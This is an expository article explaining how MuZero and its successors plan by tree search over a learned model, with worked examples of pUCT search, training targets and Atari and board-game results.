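# Planning in MuZero and EfficientZero: how learned agents search for high-value actions, and what that shows

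## What planning means in reinforcement learning

DeepMind researchers introduced MuZero, a program that learns to play games, in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). They reported that it matched the superhuman play of an earlier program, AlphaZero, at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and set what was then a record across 57 Atari video games, without being given the rules of any of them. MuZero learns from experience to predict what follows from an action. Before it acts, it searches through imagined sequences of actions for one with a high predicted reward. EfficientZero, a 2021 modification, keeps this scheme but changes how the program trains its predictions.

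MuZero and EfficientZero belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long overview of the field, correctly places both among the methods that plan at the moment of decision. But planning has several meanings, and while MuZero plans in some of these senses by design, only experiments can show whether it plans in the others.

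### Reward, return and value

The program that acts is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. For example, a maze might have one fork, with a coin worth 1 point on the left and a corridor two cells long on the right that leads to a chest worth 10. Reaching the coin or the chest ends the game. The state is the cell the agent occupies, the actions are the directions open to it, and every step gives a reward of 0 except the one that reaches the coin or the chest.

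To choose well at the fork, the agent needs some way to compare 1 point now with 10 points later. The return provides it. It adds up the rewards from the present step onward, each multiplied by a power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With γ = 0.9, going left yields a return of 1 and going straight to the chest yields 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. With γ = 0.3, the chest is worth 0.9, so going left for the coin is better. Discounting keeps the return finite in games that never end. It also favours getting rewards sooner. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Designers usually fix γ in advance, so the best action depends partly on a number the agent did not learn.

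A policy, written π, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect, on average, if it starts there and follows the policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots \mid s_t = s \,\right]$$

𝔼 stands for an average over the policy's random choices and any chance events in the environment. With γ = 0.9, the fork has a value of (1 + 8.1) / 2 = 4.55 for an agent that tosses a coin there and then walks straight ahead, and 8.1 for one that always turns right. Actions have values too. For an agent that walks straight on through the corridor after the fork, turning left at the fork is worth 1 and turning right is worth 8.1.

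The return has a recursive form, $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, and search programs rely heavily on it. The last cell before the chest has a value of 10, the cell before that 9, and the fork 8.1. An agent at the fork that already knows the first corridor cell is worth 9 can look one step ahead, compute 0 + 0.9 × 9, and stop, which saves two steps. Search in Go would be infeasible without this shortcut, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with depth. No table could hold a value for every Go position, so programs estimate values with a neural network, and the estimates can be wrong.

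### Models and their uses

A model lets the agent predict what would follow from an action without taking it. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) describe this in terms of reversibility in their survey, *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. With a model, an agent can return to the same state repeatedly and try different actions, whereas in the real environment it has to continue from the state its last action led to. Taking the coin in the real maze ends the game, but in a model the agent can take the coin, register the 1 point, go back to the fork and try the corridor.

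Model-free agents do without this. They adjust a policy or a value function directly from the rewards they receive, so such an agent must reach the chest by chance several times before its estimate for going right rises above 1. Moerland and colleagues use the word planning only for methods that use a model and store a local solution, which covers only some states, usually those near the current one. They define reinforcement learning as storing a global solution, which is a policy or a value function for the entire state space. Model-based reinforcement learning combines a model with a global solution. AlphaZero and MuZero both do this, but AlphaZero's programmers supplied the rules of the game as its model, while MuZero's model consists of networks that learn from experience to predict what follows from an action.

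An agent can use its model when it acts or only while it trains. In decision-time planning, the agent reaches the fork, predicts the consequences of going left and right, and compares them before it moves. In what Murphy calls background planning, the agent generates imaginary trips through the maze during training and uses them to improve its policy, which then picks a direction at the fork without looking ahead. Dyna, an architecture from 1990, is the classic example. Watching an agent turn right doesn't show which kind of planning it uses, but the difference is more likely to appear when circumstances change. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) say that decision-time planning helps agents adapt quickly to new scenarios, though they think it may fall short in games of long-range strategy or where rewards are rare.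 They say background planners, like model-free agents, are brittle when a test differs from what they saw in training.

MuZero's search selects actions and produces targets that the networks learn to match. Hamrick and colleagues also distinguish between selecting actions during training, which determines what experience the agent learns from, and selecting them at test time, which affects only the agent's score. A designer can use search for any of these purposes without using it for the others, so an agent may become skilled through planning in training and then play without planning.

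### From AlphaZero to MuZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in 2018, used the known rules of Go, chess and shogi to search for moves. Its search method, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), builds a tree of imagined action sequences and explores the promising branches most. One neural network supplied the search with a policy and a value. As Murphy explains, the policy controlled the breadth of the search by directing it toward likely moves, and the value controlled the depth by estimating the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, so that the search didn't have to play the game to its end. AlphaZero learned from games against itself, without human examples.

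In a second line of work, researchers began to train models solely to predict value. Schrittwieser and colleagues trace this to the predictron of 2017, a network with a small abstract decision process among its hidden layers. Training pushes the sum of rewards along that process toward the value expected in the real environment, and the intermediate states need not resemble real ones. The predictron did not model actions, so it could evaluate a situation but could not compare moves. Value prediction networks, also from 2017, added real actions and a simple look-ahead search. Training made the predicted rewards along the resulting action sequence match those of the environment. These networks did not predict a policy, so only values guided the search. MuZero joined the two lines in 2019. It runs AlphaZero's kind of search, guided by a policy and a value, over a model that learns only what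 the search needs.

### Two meanings of "implicit"

Researchers describe MuZero's model as implicit, and they also write about implicit planning. The two uses of the word refer to different parts of an agent, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about MuZero.

An implicit model is not trained to reproduce what the agent observes. In MuZero, one network turns the board or screen into a latent state, a vector of numbers that represents a real or imagined situation. A second network takes a latent state and an action and outputs a reward and the next latent state. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with their targets. The latent state doesn't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen. A model of the maze trained this way could leave out the look of the walls and the shape of the corridor and keep only the fact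 that a reward of 10 lies three moves to the right. Grimm and colleagues argue for such models, under the name of value equivalence, in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They reason that an agent has limited capacity to represent its world and does better to use that capacity for what planning needs.

Whether planning is implicit depends on the procedure that uses the model. In MuZero this procedure is explicit, because programmers wrote the tree-search code and training does not change it. When Moerland and colleagues compare methods, they list MuZero as having a value-equivalent model and an explicit search. But they also discuss it in a chapter on "implicit model-based" reinforcement learning, a label that could mislead readers into thinking that MuZero's planning is hidden in its networks.

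Their category of implicit planning is broad. It includes value iteration networks, whose designers built a known planning algorithm into the layers. It also includes the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, built from standard components with no planning structure. Planning in the DRC would be far more surprising than in a value iteration network, because training must have produced it. The term network-internal planning covers planning that a network's own activations carry out, with no search routine.

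### Three places where planning could sit

In an agent like MuZero, planning could happen in the search routine, in a policy network that has learned from the results of search, or in look-ahead that a network computes internally.

MuZero makes 800 passes through its search tree for each move in board games and 50 for each search in Atari. Its search routine is designed to tend to direct those passes toward actions with high predicted value, so the code is enough to establish that MuZero searches for such actions. But the predictions can be wrong. Suppose that the learned value of the first corridor cell is 0.5, where the true figure is 9, and that the search looks only one step ahead. It computes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for going right and prefers the coin. The agent then misses most of the available reward, even though the search worked correctly. Whether high predicted value means high actual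 reward depends on the quality of the learned parts, which has to be measured. The contribution of the search also has to be measured, because if the policy network on its own would turn right 99 times in 100, a search that recommends turning right adds very little.

This second possibility is realistic because MuZero trains its policy network to match the search's recommendations. After enough training, the network may reproduce in a single step what the search would have recommended, which is called amortised search. In 2019, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported a sign of this on Atari, where the trained agent still played well when it chose moves using the policy network alone. They suggested that the raw policy had learned "to internalise the benefits of search". However, the experiment measured only scores, which a network could earn either by working out consequences internally or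 by recognising situations in which a certain action has tended to be right.

Researchers disagree about whether amortised search counts as planning. Moerland and colleagues' definition excludes it, because this kind of policy network uses no model and stores a global solution. Guez and colleagues doubt that a definition should depend on the mechanism, and ask whether it would be right to say that a deep network does not plan if it emulated a planner almost perfectly. They look instead for three properties in the agent's behaviour: it generalises across a vast number of situations, learns from relatively little data, and performs better with more thinking time. The first two seem weak evidence of look-ahead, because a network might generalise well or learn quickly for other reasons. The third is stronger evidence, because extra time is useful to a network that works through consequences step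 by step but has no obvious use for one that only recalls the search's answers.

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC by model-free methods on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The DRC solved considerably more levels when it could run for a while before its first move. In 2025 researchers looked for the mechanism inside Sokoban agents trained this way. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that forms an internal plan for a box and, in some of the cases shown, replaces it when it turns out not to work. The paper suggests that the agent perhaps has a learned "implicit" model of the game, meaning one that no designer gave the network as a separate part. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered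 a Sokoban network and found activations that store the direction in which a box will move from each square. The network's weights extend these stored paths forward from the boxes and backward from the goals.

The DRC and the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied contain no search routine, so any claim that they plan depends on experimental evidence. The claim that MuZero's networks themselves look ahead also depends on experiments, but the results are harder to interpret because MuZero's search routine alone could explain the foresight in its play.

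## How MuZero searches for a high-value action

MuZero runs a new search before each move. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes this as decision-time planning in a learned latent space. The search consists of several small operations, which are easier to understand one at a time.

### Three learned functions

MuZero's model has three parts, all of them neural networks. With θ for the adjustable weights of the networks, they are

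$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

Here t counts real time steps and k counts imagined ones.

The representation function h takes the agent's observations so far and outputs the latent state $s^0$, from which the search starts. In Atari its input is the last 32 screens, each 96 by 96 pixels in colour, together with the 32 actions that led to them. DeepMind included the actions because a button press in Atari doesn't always have a visible effect. The output is a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. For Go and shogi the input is the last 8 board positions. For chess it is the last 100, so that the network can predict draws correctly.

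The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an imagined action, and outputs the predicted reward and the next latent state. In Go, the action is encoded as a 19 by 19 grid of zeros with a single 1 where the stone would go. Because g can take its own output as input, the search can chain together any number of imagined actions without a new observation of the board or screen. g always produces the same output for the same input, so it cannot represent chance.

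The prediction function f takes a latent state and outputs a policy and a value. In the maze with the coin and the chest, h would turn the view at the fork into $s^0$. Given $s^0$ and the action "right", g would output a reward of 0 and a new latent state. A well-trained f would output a value of about 9 for that new state.

*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning latent models for linear systems, calls the latent model MuZero's major innovation and notes that it lets MuZero search without predicting Atari screens pixel by pixel.

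### Selection, expansion and backup

The nodes of the search tree are latent states and its edges are actions. For each edge, the program stores the number of simulations that have taken it (N), their mean return (Q), the policy prior (P), the predicted reward, and the latent state the action leads to.

A simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program repeatedly takes the action with the highest pUCT score (the letters stand for probabilistic upper confidence tree), until it comes to an action that no earlier simulation has tried:

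$$\text{score}(a) = Q(s,a) + C_s\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_s}}{1+N(s,a)}, \qquad C_s = c_1 + \log\frac{N_s+c_2+1}{c_2}$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of times the search has taken any action from state s. Schrittwieser and colleagues set $c_1$ to 1.25 and $c_2$ to 19652. Q favours actions that have led to high returns so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is larger for actions with a high prior, grows slowly as visits to the node accumulate, and shrinks each time the search takes that action. The logarithm matters little at this scale, since $C_s$ is 1.253 after 50 visits and 1.290 after 800. The search is therefore guided by both the prior and Q, which can favour different actions. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) write in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* that visits go "towards high policy and high value actions".

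When the program reaches the untried action, expansion begins. The program calls g once to get the reward and the new latent state, then calls f once to get that state's policy and value. It adds the state to the tree as a new node. Each action from the new node starts with N = 0, Q = 0 and a prior taken from the policy. Selection needs no calls to g or f, because the program looks up the latent states and rewards that earlier simulations stored.

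In the backup, the program returns along the path and updates every edge on it. If the simulation ended at leaf $s^l$, the return credited to the action $a^k$ is

$$G^k = r^k + \gamma r^{k+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{\,l-k} r^l + \gamma^{\,l-k+1} v^l$$

and the edge's statistics become

$$Q(s^{k-1},a^k) \leftarrow \frac{N(s^{k-1},a^k)\,Q(s^{k-1},a^k) + G^k}{N(s^{k-1},a^k)+1}, \qquad N(s^{k-1},a^k) \leftarrow N(s^{k-1},a^k)+1$$

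Q is thus a running average of the returns the search has estimated from that action onward. The sum printed in the 2019 preprint starts one reward later and omits $r^k$, the reward for the action itself. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) include this reward when they restate the algorithm in *OptionZero*. So does DeepMind's pseudocode for a later version, which the GitHub user Mononofu (2022) posted as *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero*. In two-player games, the pseudocode also reverses the sign of the value at nodes where the opponent is to move, since a position that is good for one side is bad for the other.

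### Fifty simulations with two actions

Suppose the agent can take action A or action B. The policy network gives A a prior of 0.8 and B a prior of 0.2, but every simulation through A returns 0.3 and every one through B returns 0.9. There are no intermediate rewards, the discount factor is 1, and the program doesn't rescale the returns. The policy network therefore gives the higher prior to A, although the rest of the model predicts a higher return for B.

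Before the first simulation both scores are 0, and the higher prior breaks the tie in favour of A. The pUCT formula decides the rest:

| Simulation | Visits before it (A, B) | Score of A | Score of B | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.800 | 0.250 | A |
| 7 | 6, 0 | 0.650 | 0.613 | A |
| 8 | 7, 0 | 0.631 | 0.662 | B |
| 9 | 7, 1 | 0.654 | 1.254 | B |
| 29 | 7, 21 | 0.962 | 0.960 | A |
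| 50 | 10, 39 | 0.938 | 0.944 | B |

The first seven simulations all go to A, while B's bonus grows. At the eighth simulation, the program tries B, gets a return of 0.9, and keeps choosing it through simulation 28. A's bonus then grows large enough for three more visits, at simulations 29, 36 and 43. The search ends with 10 visits to A and 40 to B. The mean of the 50 returns, 0.78, is the search's estimate of the situation's value.

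Suppose the model's prediction of 0.9 for B is wrong and B actually returns 0.1. Every number in the table stays the same, because the search uses only the model's predictions. An agent that chose at random according to the priors would receive 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26 on average. One that chose in proportion to the visit counts would receive 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14, so searching makes the agent worse in this case. A longer search would favor the wrong action even more strongly, with visit counts of 47 to 753 after 800 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues cite a proof that this family of searches converges on the best policy in single-agent problems as the number of simulations grows. With a learned model, however, that can only be the best policy for the problem as the model represents it.

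A low prior can also keep the search from trying a good action. If B's prior were 0.01, the search would not try B until about the 730th simulation, so a search of 50 simulations would never find that the model's value for it is 0.9. To guard against this, the program mixes random noise into the priors at the root when it generates games for training. If the noise has a tenth of the total weight, as in DeepMind's pseudocode, B's prior could rise to as much as 0.109. At that prior, the search would try B within 20 simulations.

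### Rescaled values

The example works because its returns lie between 0 and 1, the same order of magnitude as the exploration bonus. Atari scores can run to hundreds of thousands. If A returned 300 and B returned 900, the raw formula would never select B in 50 simulations, since B's bonus would stay below 2 while A's value was 300. MuZero therefore replaces Q in the pUCT formula with

$$\overline{Q}(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - \min Q}{\max Q - \min Q}$$

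where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. Schrittwieser and colleagues could have used the highest possible score of each game instead, but this would have meant supplying knowledge about every game by hand.

The search therefore responds to relative differences between values. If all values in a tree lie between 0.500 and 0.501, the rescaling stretches this range to the interval from 0 to 1, and the gap affects the search as much as a gap of hundreds of points would. For board games, where the range of results is known in advance, the pseudocode lets the programmer set fixed bounds, which makes the search behave exactly as AlphaZero's does.

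### From visit counts to a move

MuZero chooses its real action from the visit counts at the root:

$$p_a = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

T, the temperature, controls how strongly the agent favours the most visited action. If the search visits action A 10 times and action B 40 times, the agent chooses B with a probability of 80% at a temperature of 1, 94% at 0.5 and 99.6% at 0.25. As T approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most visited action approaches 100%. For Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues kept T at 1 for the first 500,000 training steps, then lowered it to 0.5 for the next 250,000 and 0.25 for the last 250,000. The agent therefore tried many different actions early on and fewer as its predictions improved.

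Using visit counts has an advantage over taking the action with the highest Q. An action visited only once may have a high average because of an overestimate at a single leaf. An action collects 40 of 50 visits only if its average stays high as the search explores what follows, or if its prior is very high.

### What MuZero learns that AlphaZero had

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to determine the position after each imagined move, the moves available at each node, and whether the game was over. MuZero's networks have to learn a substitute for the rules in each case.

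The dynamics function substitutes for the environment's transitions. At the root of the search tree, MuZero gets a list of legal actions from the environment and excludes all others. Deeper in the tree it has no such list, so it can explore illegal moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that this works because the policy network rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur in the games it trains on.

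AlphaZero's search stopped at checkmate and used the true result, but MuZero's search can continue past checkmate into positions that don't exist. During training, DeepMind treated the end of a game as a state that lasts forever, so that the network would learn to keep predicting the same value there. If the network gets this wrong, the search can overvalue a move based on predictions about what happens after the game has ended.

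| Part of the agent | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| State after an imagined action | Rules, supplied by programmers | Learned |
| Legal actions at the root | Rules | List from the environment |
| Legal actions deeper in the tree | Rules | Learned, through the policy |
| End of the game within the tree | Rules | Learned, through the model's predictions |
| Policy prior and value | Learned | Learned |
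| Selection, expansion, backup and choice by visit counts | Written by hand | Written by hand |
| Number of simulations, constants and temperature | Set by designers | Set by designers |

DeepMind's claim that MuZero plays without knowing the rules therefore applies to its look-ahead. The real game still enforces the rules, lists the legal moves before each search and reports the result. The input format also contains some knowledge of the game. In chess, programmers encoded each move in eight grids that mark where the piece starts, where it lands and, if a pawn is promoted, what it becomes. But MuZero had to learn what a move leads to, which is the most important part.

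Because the search code is fixed, an untrained MuZero with random weights would already search for actions with high predicted value, but those predictions would have no connection to the game.

### The results of 2019 and 2020

When both programs ran 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. MuZero used less computation at each node, with networks of 16 blocks of layers compared with AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero may be storing computation in the latent states, so that each further step of g deepens its understanding of the position.

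In Atari, MuZero ran 50 simulations per search and searched on every fourth frame, repeating the chosen action in between. Results across games are usually given as human-normalised scores, where 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human tester. The table compares MuZero with model-free agents of the time, none of which searched. A variant, MuZero Reanalyze, searches its old games again to learn more from limited experience.

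| Agent | Frames of experience | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20.0 billion | 2,041.1% | 4,999.2% |
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,920.6% | 4,024.9% |
| Ape-X | 22.8 billion | 434.1% | 1,695.6% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731.1% | 2,168.9% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not reported |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 231.1% | not reported |
| IMPALA | 200 million | 191.8% | 957.6% |

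MuZero's median score is only about 6% above that of R2D2, the previous record holder, though MuZero used roughly half as much experience and beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. The gap is wider with 200 million frames, where MuZero Reanalyze's median was 1.7 times LASER's. We can't tell from these scores how much of the lead comes from search, because the agents also differ in their networks and training.

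MuZero also failed in some games, which the averages don't show. It scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human tester scored 4,753, and 0.4 in *Venture*, where the human scored 1,188. In *Skiing* it did worse than random play. Very rare rewards are a likely reason for the failure in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A search can only steer toward rewards that the model predicts, and an agent that has never scored has no examples to learn from.

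Results for single games also varied widely between training runs. In the supplement to the journal version, Schrittwieser and colleagues report ten runs on each of five games. In *Q\*bert*, the mean score was 237,394 with a standard deviation of 193,266, while MuZero's score in the main results was 72,276. Scores in *Ms. Pac-Man* varied much less, with a mean of 210,060 and a standard deviation of 15,521.

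### Too many actions to list

When MuZero expands a node, it creates an edge for every possible action. This is practical for the 18 actions of Atari or the 362 of Go. But a simulated human body may have 21 dimensions of movement, and even three settings for each would give over 10 billion combinations. Sampled MuZero, which Hubert and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead draws a small number of actions from the policy network at each new node and searches only among those.

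The sampling requires a correction to pUCT. The policy has already had its say in which actions enter the tree, so using its probabilities again as priors would count them twice. Hubert and colleagues replace the prior with

$$\hat\pi_\beta(s,a) \propto \frac{\hat\beta(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}\,\pi(s,a)$$

where β is the distribution from which the program draws actions and β̂ is the share of the draws that each action received. If the program samples directly from the policy, β and π cancel, and the search starts with a nearly even prior over its candidates.

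In Go, an agent that sampled 50 of the 362 moves performed almost as well as a MuZero that considered them all. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, two samples were too few, but with three the agent rapidly approached full performance. Both experiments used a single training run per setting. Sampled MuZero also learned to control the 21-dimensional body from raw pixels, and on tasks with a 56-dimensional body it beat earlier results with less than a tenth of the experience. However, on the hardest version of a benchmark that adds delays and noise, its humanoid scored 1.19, while DMPO, a model-free agent, scored 1.40. Neither had learned much, since Sampled MuZero scored 289 on the easy version. Sampling also makes the search more dependent on the policy, because the search cannot choose an action that was never sampled from the policy, however high its value.

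### Luck

The original dynamics function predicts a single next state for each action, which can cause errors in the search when the environment involves chance. For example, a room might contain a prize worth 1 on half of the agent's visits and a trap on the other half. After entering, the agent sees which is there, grabs the prize if there is one, and otherwise leaves with 0. Entering is therefore worth 0.5. But the agent only grabbed when it saw the prize, so every grab in its experience earned 1. A model that receives the actions but not what the agent saw will learn that "enter, then grab" is worth 1. The search will then favour this branch and overrate the room, and the agent may turn down a certain reward of 0.6 elsewhere.

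*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses this error and reports that MuZero nevertheless did surprisingly well in environments with chance. Some of the reasons were visible in its search trees. The policy prior made the search less likely to open the misleading branch, unless the action that led there was also the most probable one. The network's first estimate, which covered only the action of entering, was correct. It kept its weight in the average until many simulations had run, so a longer search can do harm in this case.

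*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, 2022) describes an extension, Stochastic MuZero, that removes the limit. It splits each transition into two steps. The agent's action leads to an afterstate, such as a backgammon board after a player has moved but before the opponent rolls the dice, and a chance outcome then leads to the next state. The search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the program selects actions by pUCT, and chance nodes, where it draws outcomes according to their predicted probabilities, whether or not they are favorable. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) explains that the model needs five functions for planning, including a separate dynamics function and prediction function for afterstates.

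Stochastic MuZero matched the original MuZero's strength in Go. Its learned model settled on a single chance outcome for each move in Go, which is correct because the game has no randomness, and on 21 in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. It also beat the backgammon program GNUbg Grandmaster, which examines several million positions on average, with a far smaller search. Schrittwieser calls its performance in the number puzzle *2048* superior to that of earlier agents that had a simulator of the game, but *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* puts its average at about 510,000 points and calls this comparable to other learning algorithms. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes an algorithm based on Stochastic MuZero that combines chance nodes with a more efficient way of training.

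### One edge, several actions

In MuZero each edge of the tree stands for one action, so a search of 50 simulations can look at most 50 actions ahead, and usually far fewer. OptionZero lets an edge stand for a sequence of actions, called an option. For each latent state, an additional network output predicts the longest sequence that the policy would follow with a probability above 0.5. If each successive action has a probability of 0.8, that sequence is three actions long, since 0.8³ is 0.512 and 0.8⁴ is 0.41. The dynamics function learns to predict the latent state after the whole sequence in one call, and the search uses pUCT to choose between the option and its first action alone.

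Huang and colleagues tested OptionZero on 26 Atari games. With options of up to three actions, its mean human-normalised score was 1,054.30%, against 922.72% for their own version of MuZero. This is an increase of about 14%; the 131.58% improvement given in the abstract is the difference in percentage points. Their MuZero was far weaker than DeepMind's, scoring 3,696 points in *Ms. Pac-Man* compared with over 230,000 for the 2019 agent, so it is unclear whether options would improve a fully trained agent as much.

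The average depth of the search tree rose from 14.5 actions to 20.7 with options of up to three actions, and to 24.9 with options of up to six. Deeper search did not always lead to better play. The mean score was lower with options of up to six actions (1,025.56%) than with options of up to three. In *Bank Heist* the score fell from 1,098 to 950 and then to 907 as options got longer, probably because the dynamics function had more combinations of actions to learn. In *Hero*, an adventure game, the average depth fell from 22.3 to 12.2 while the score rose from 13,568 to 19,919.

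## How search and the policy network train each other

MuZero plays poorly at first and improves because it stores the result of every search and trains its networks to predict it. The improved networks then guide the next searches. The policy network learns to choose some good moves that previously required search, which makes it harder to tell how much of a trained agent's skill comes from the network and how much from the search.

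### The three targets

DeepMind ran self-play and training at the same time. Self-play used a recent copy of the networks, updated every 1,000 training steps. For each move, the program stored the observation, the action, the reward u, the search policy π and the search value ν, the mean return that the search estimated at the root. The program trained the networks on positions from this store. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 of Google's TPU chips for self-play and 16 for training, so most of the computation went into searching.

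The search policy is the target for the policy network. In the earlier two-action example, the policy prior is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the model predicts returns of 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B. Fifty simulations end with 10 visits to A and 40 to B, so the target is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Training reduces the cross-entropy, −Σ π(a) log p(a), between the target π and the network's output p. The cross-entropy is 1.33 for the prior and falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the network's output matches the target.

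If the network learned this target exactly, the next search of the same situation would visit A twice and B 48 times. Training on those counts would lower the prior for A to 0.04, and a third search would not visit A. Three rounds of searching and training would turn a policy that favours A into one that always chooses B, even though the predicted returns stay at 0.3 and 0.9 throughout.

The value target adds up the rewards of the next n steps and the search value at the end of them:

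$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

In Atari, n is 10 and γ is 0.997, so the later search value has a weight of 0.97. If the agent scores nothing in between, this discounted value is the whole target. In the maze, n is 2 and γ is 0.9, so the target at the fork is 0.81 times the search value in the last corridor cell. Early in training that search value might be 5, which gives a target of 4.05. Once it reaches the correct figure of 10, the target is 8.1. Accurate value estimates therefore spread backward from the cells near the chest. In board games, the value target is the final result of the game.

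Training fits the predicted reward to the reward the agent received. Real rewards and results tie this loop to the game. Suppose again that B returns 0.1 and the model wrongly predicts 0.9. The search then produces a bad policy target, and training on it makes the policy worse. But an agent that follows this policy takes B in most games and receives 0.1, so training lowers the predicted value of B. An error about an action the agent rarely takes can last much longer, because the agent receives few real rewards that could correct it.

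### One loss over five imagined steps

A single loss function trains all the networks together:

$$l_t(\theta) = c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left(l^p_k + l^v_k + l^r_k\right)$$

Here $l^p_k$, $l^v_k$ and $l^r_k$ measure the errors in the policy, value and reward that the networks predict after k imagined steps. The first term keeps the weights small. For each training example, h turns the observations up to time t into a latent state, and g then applies the five actions the agent actually took next. The program compares the predictions at every step with what the agent recorded at that point in the game. Because h outputs no reward, the comparison of rewards begins at k = 1.

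At k = 5 the network must predict the outcome of a search that the agent ran five moves later, without receiving the observation that search started from. This prepares the networks for use inside the tree, where every node below the root is a predicted state. The errors from all the steps also adjust h and g, which have no separate loss.

Atari scores vary so much that Schrittwieser and colleagues compress them before computing the loss. A return of 10,000 becomes about 109. The network outputs probabilities for the integers from −300 to 300 rather than a single number, so a target of 3.7 becomes a weight of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. In Atari, the program also trains more often on positions where the search value differed widely from the return that followed, and gives these examples less weight to offset the bias from uneven sampling.

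Hubert and colleagues describe MuZero as two nested processes of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Within the search tree, averaging returns evaluates the policy, and directing visits toward better actions improves it. Across games, the whole search serves as the improvement step, and training then fits the network to the improved policy. This fitting can lose some of the improvement, because each search produces a policy for one situation, while the network must represent its policy for all situations with the same weights.

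### Reanalyze

A stored search policy goes out of date as the networks improve. MuZero Reanalyze, the variant for limited experience, therefore searches old positions again with the latest networks. It uses the new policies as targets in 80% of its training updates. For the value target, it replaces the stored search value with an estimate from a separate, recent copy of the network. It keeps the recorded actions and rewards.

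Fresh targets let the agent learn more from each game. Reanalyze used each stored state twice on average, while the standard version used one state in ten. To keep the value function from overfitting the smaller dataset, Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the weight of the value loss to a quarter and shortened the n-step return from 10 steps to 5. Search can therefore improve an agent without new experience, but searching an old position again cannot discover a reward the model has no basis for predicting.

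### What the search policy maximises

MuZero's search doesn't simply pick the action with the highest predicted value. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that its visit counts approximate the solution to a well-defined problem:

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_{y}\left[\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda_N \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}\right], \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|\mathcal{A}|+N}$$

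The maximum is over all policies y. The first sum is the expected value of y according to the search. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if y equals the policy prior P and grows as y moves away from it. N is the number of simulations, |𝒜| the number of actions, and c the exploration factor from the pUCT formula, about 1.25 here. The penalty weight λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so a longer search relies more on predicted values and less on the prior.

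The solution is

$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

where the number α makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-action example, λ is 0.170 after 50 simulations and α is 0.943. This gives A a probability of 0.170 × 0.8 / 0.643 = 0.21 and B the remaining 0.79. This policy has an expected value of 0.77 and a penalty of 0.13, which leaves 0.64. Keeping the prior would cost no penalty but yield only 0.42. Choosing B 99% of the time would raise the expected value to 0.89, but the penalty of 0.54 would leave just 0.35.

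The next table compares this exact solution with the visit counts from the pUCT formula. As in Grill and colleagues' work, each action's count includes one extra visit to avoid dividing by zero.

| Simulations | Penalty weight λ | Visits (A, B) | B's share of visits | B's share in the exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.330 | 7, 3 | 33% | 63% |
| 50 | 0.170 | 10, 40 | 79% | 79% |
| 800 | 0.045 | 47, 753 | 94% | 94% |

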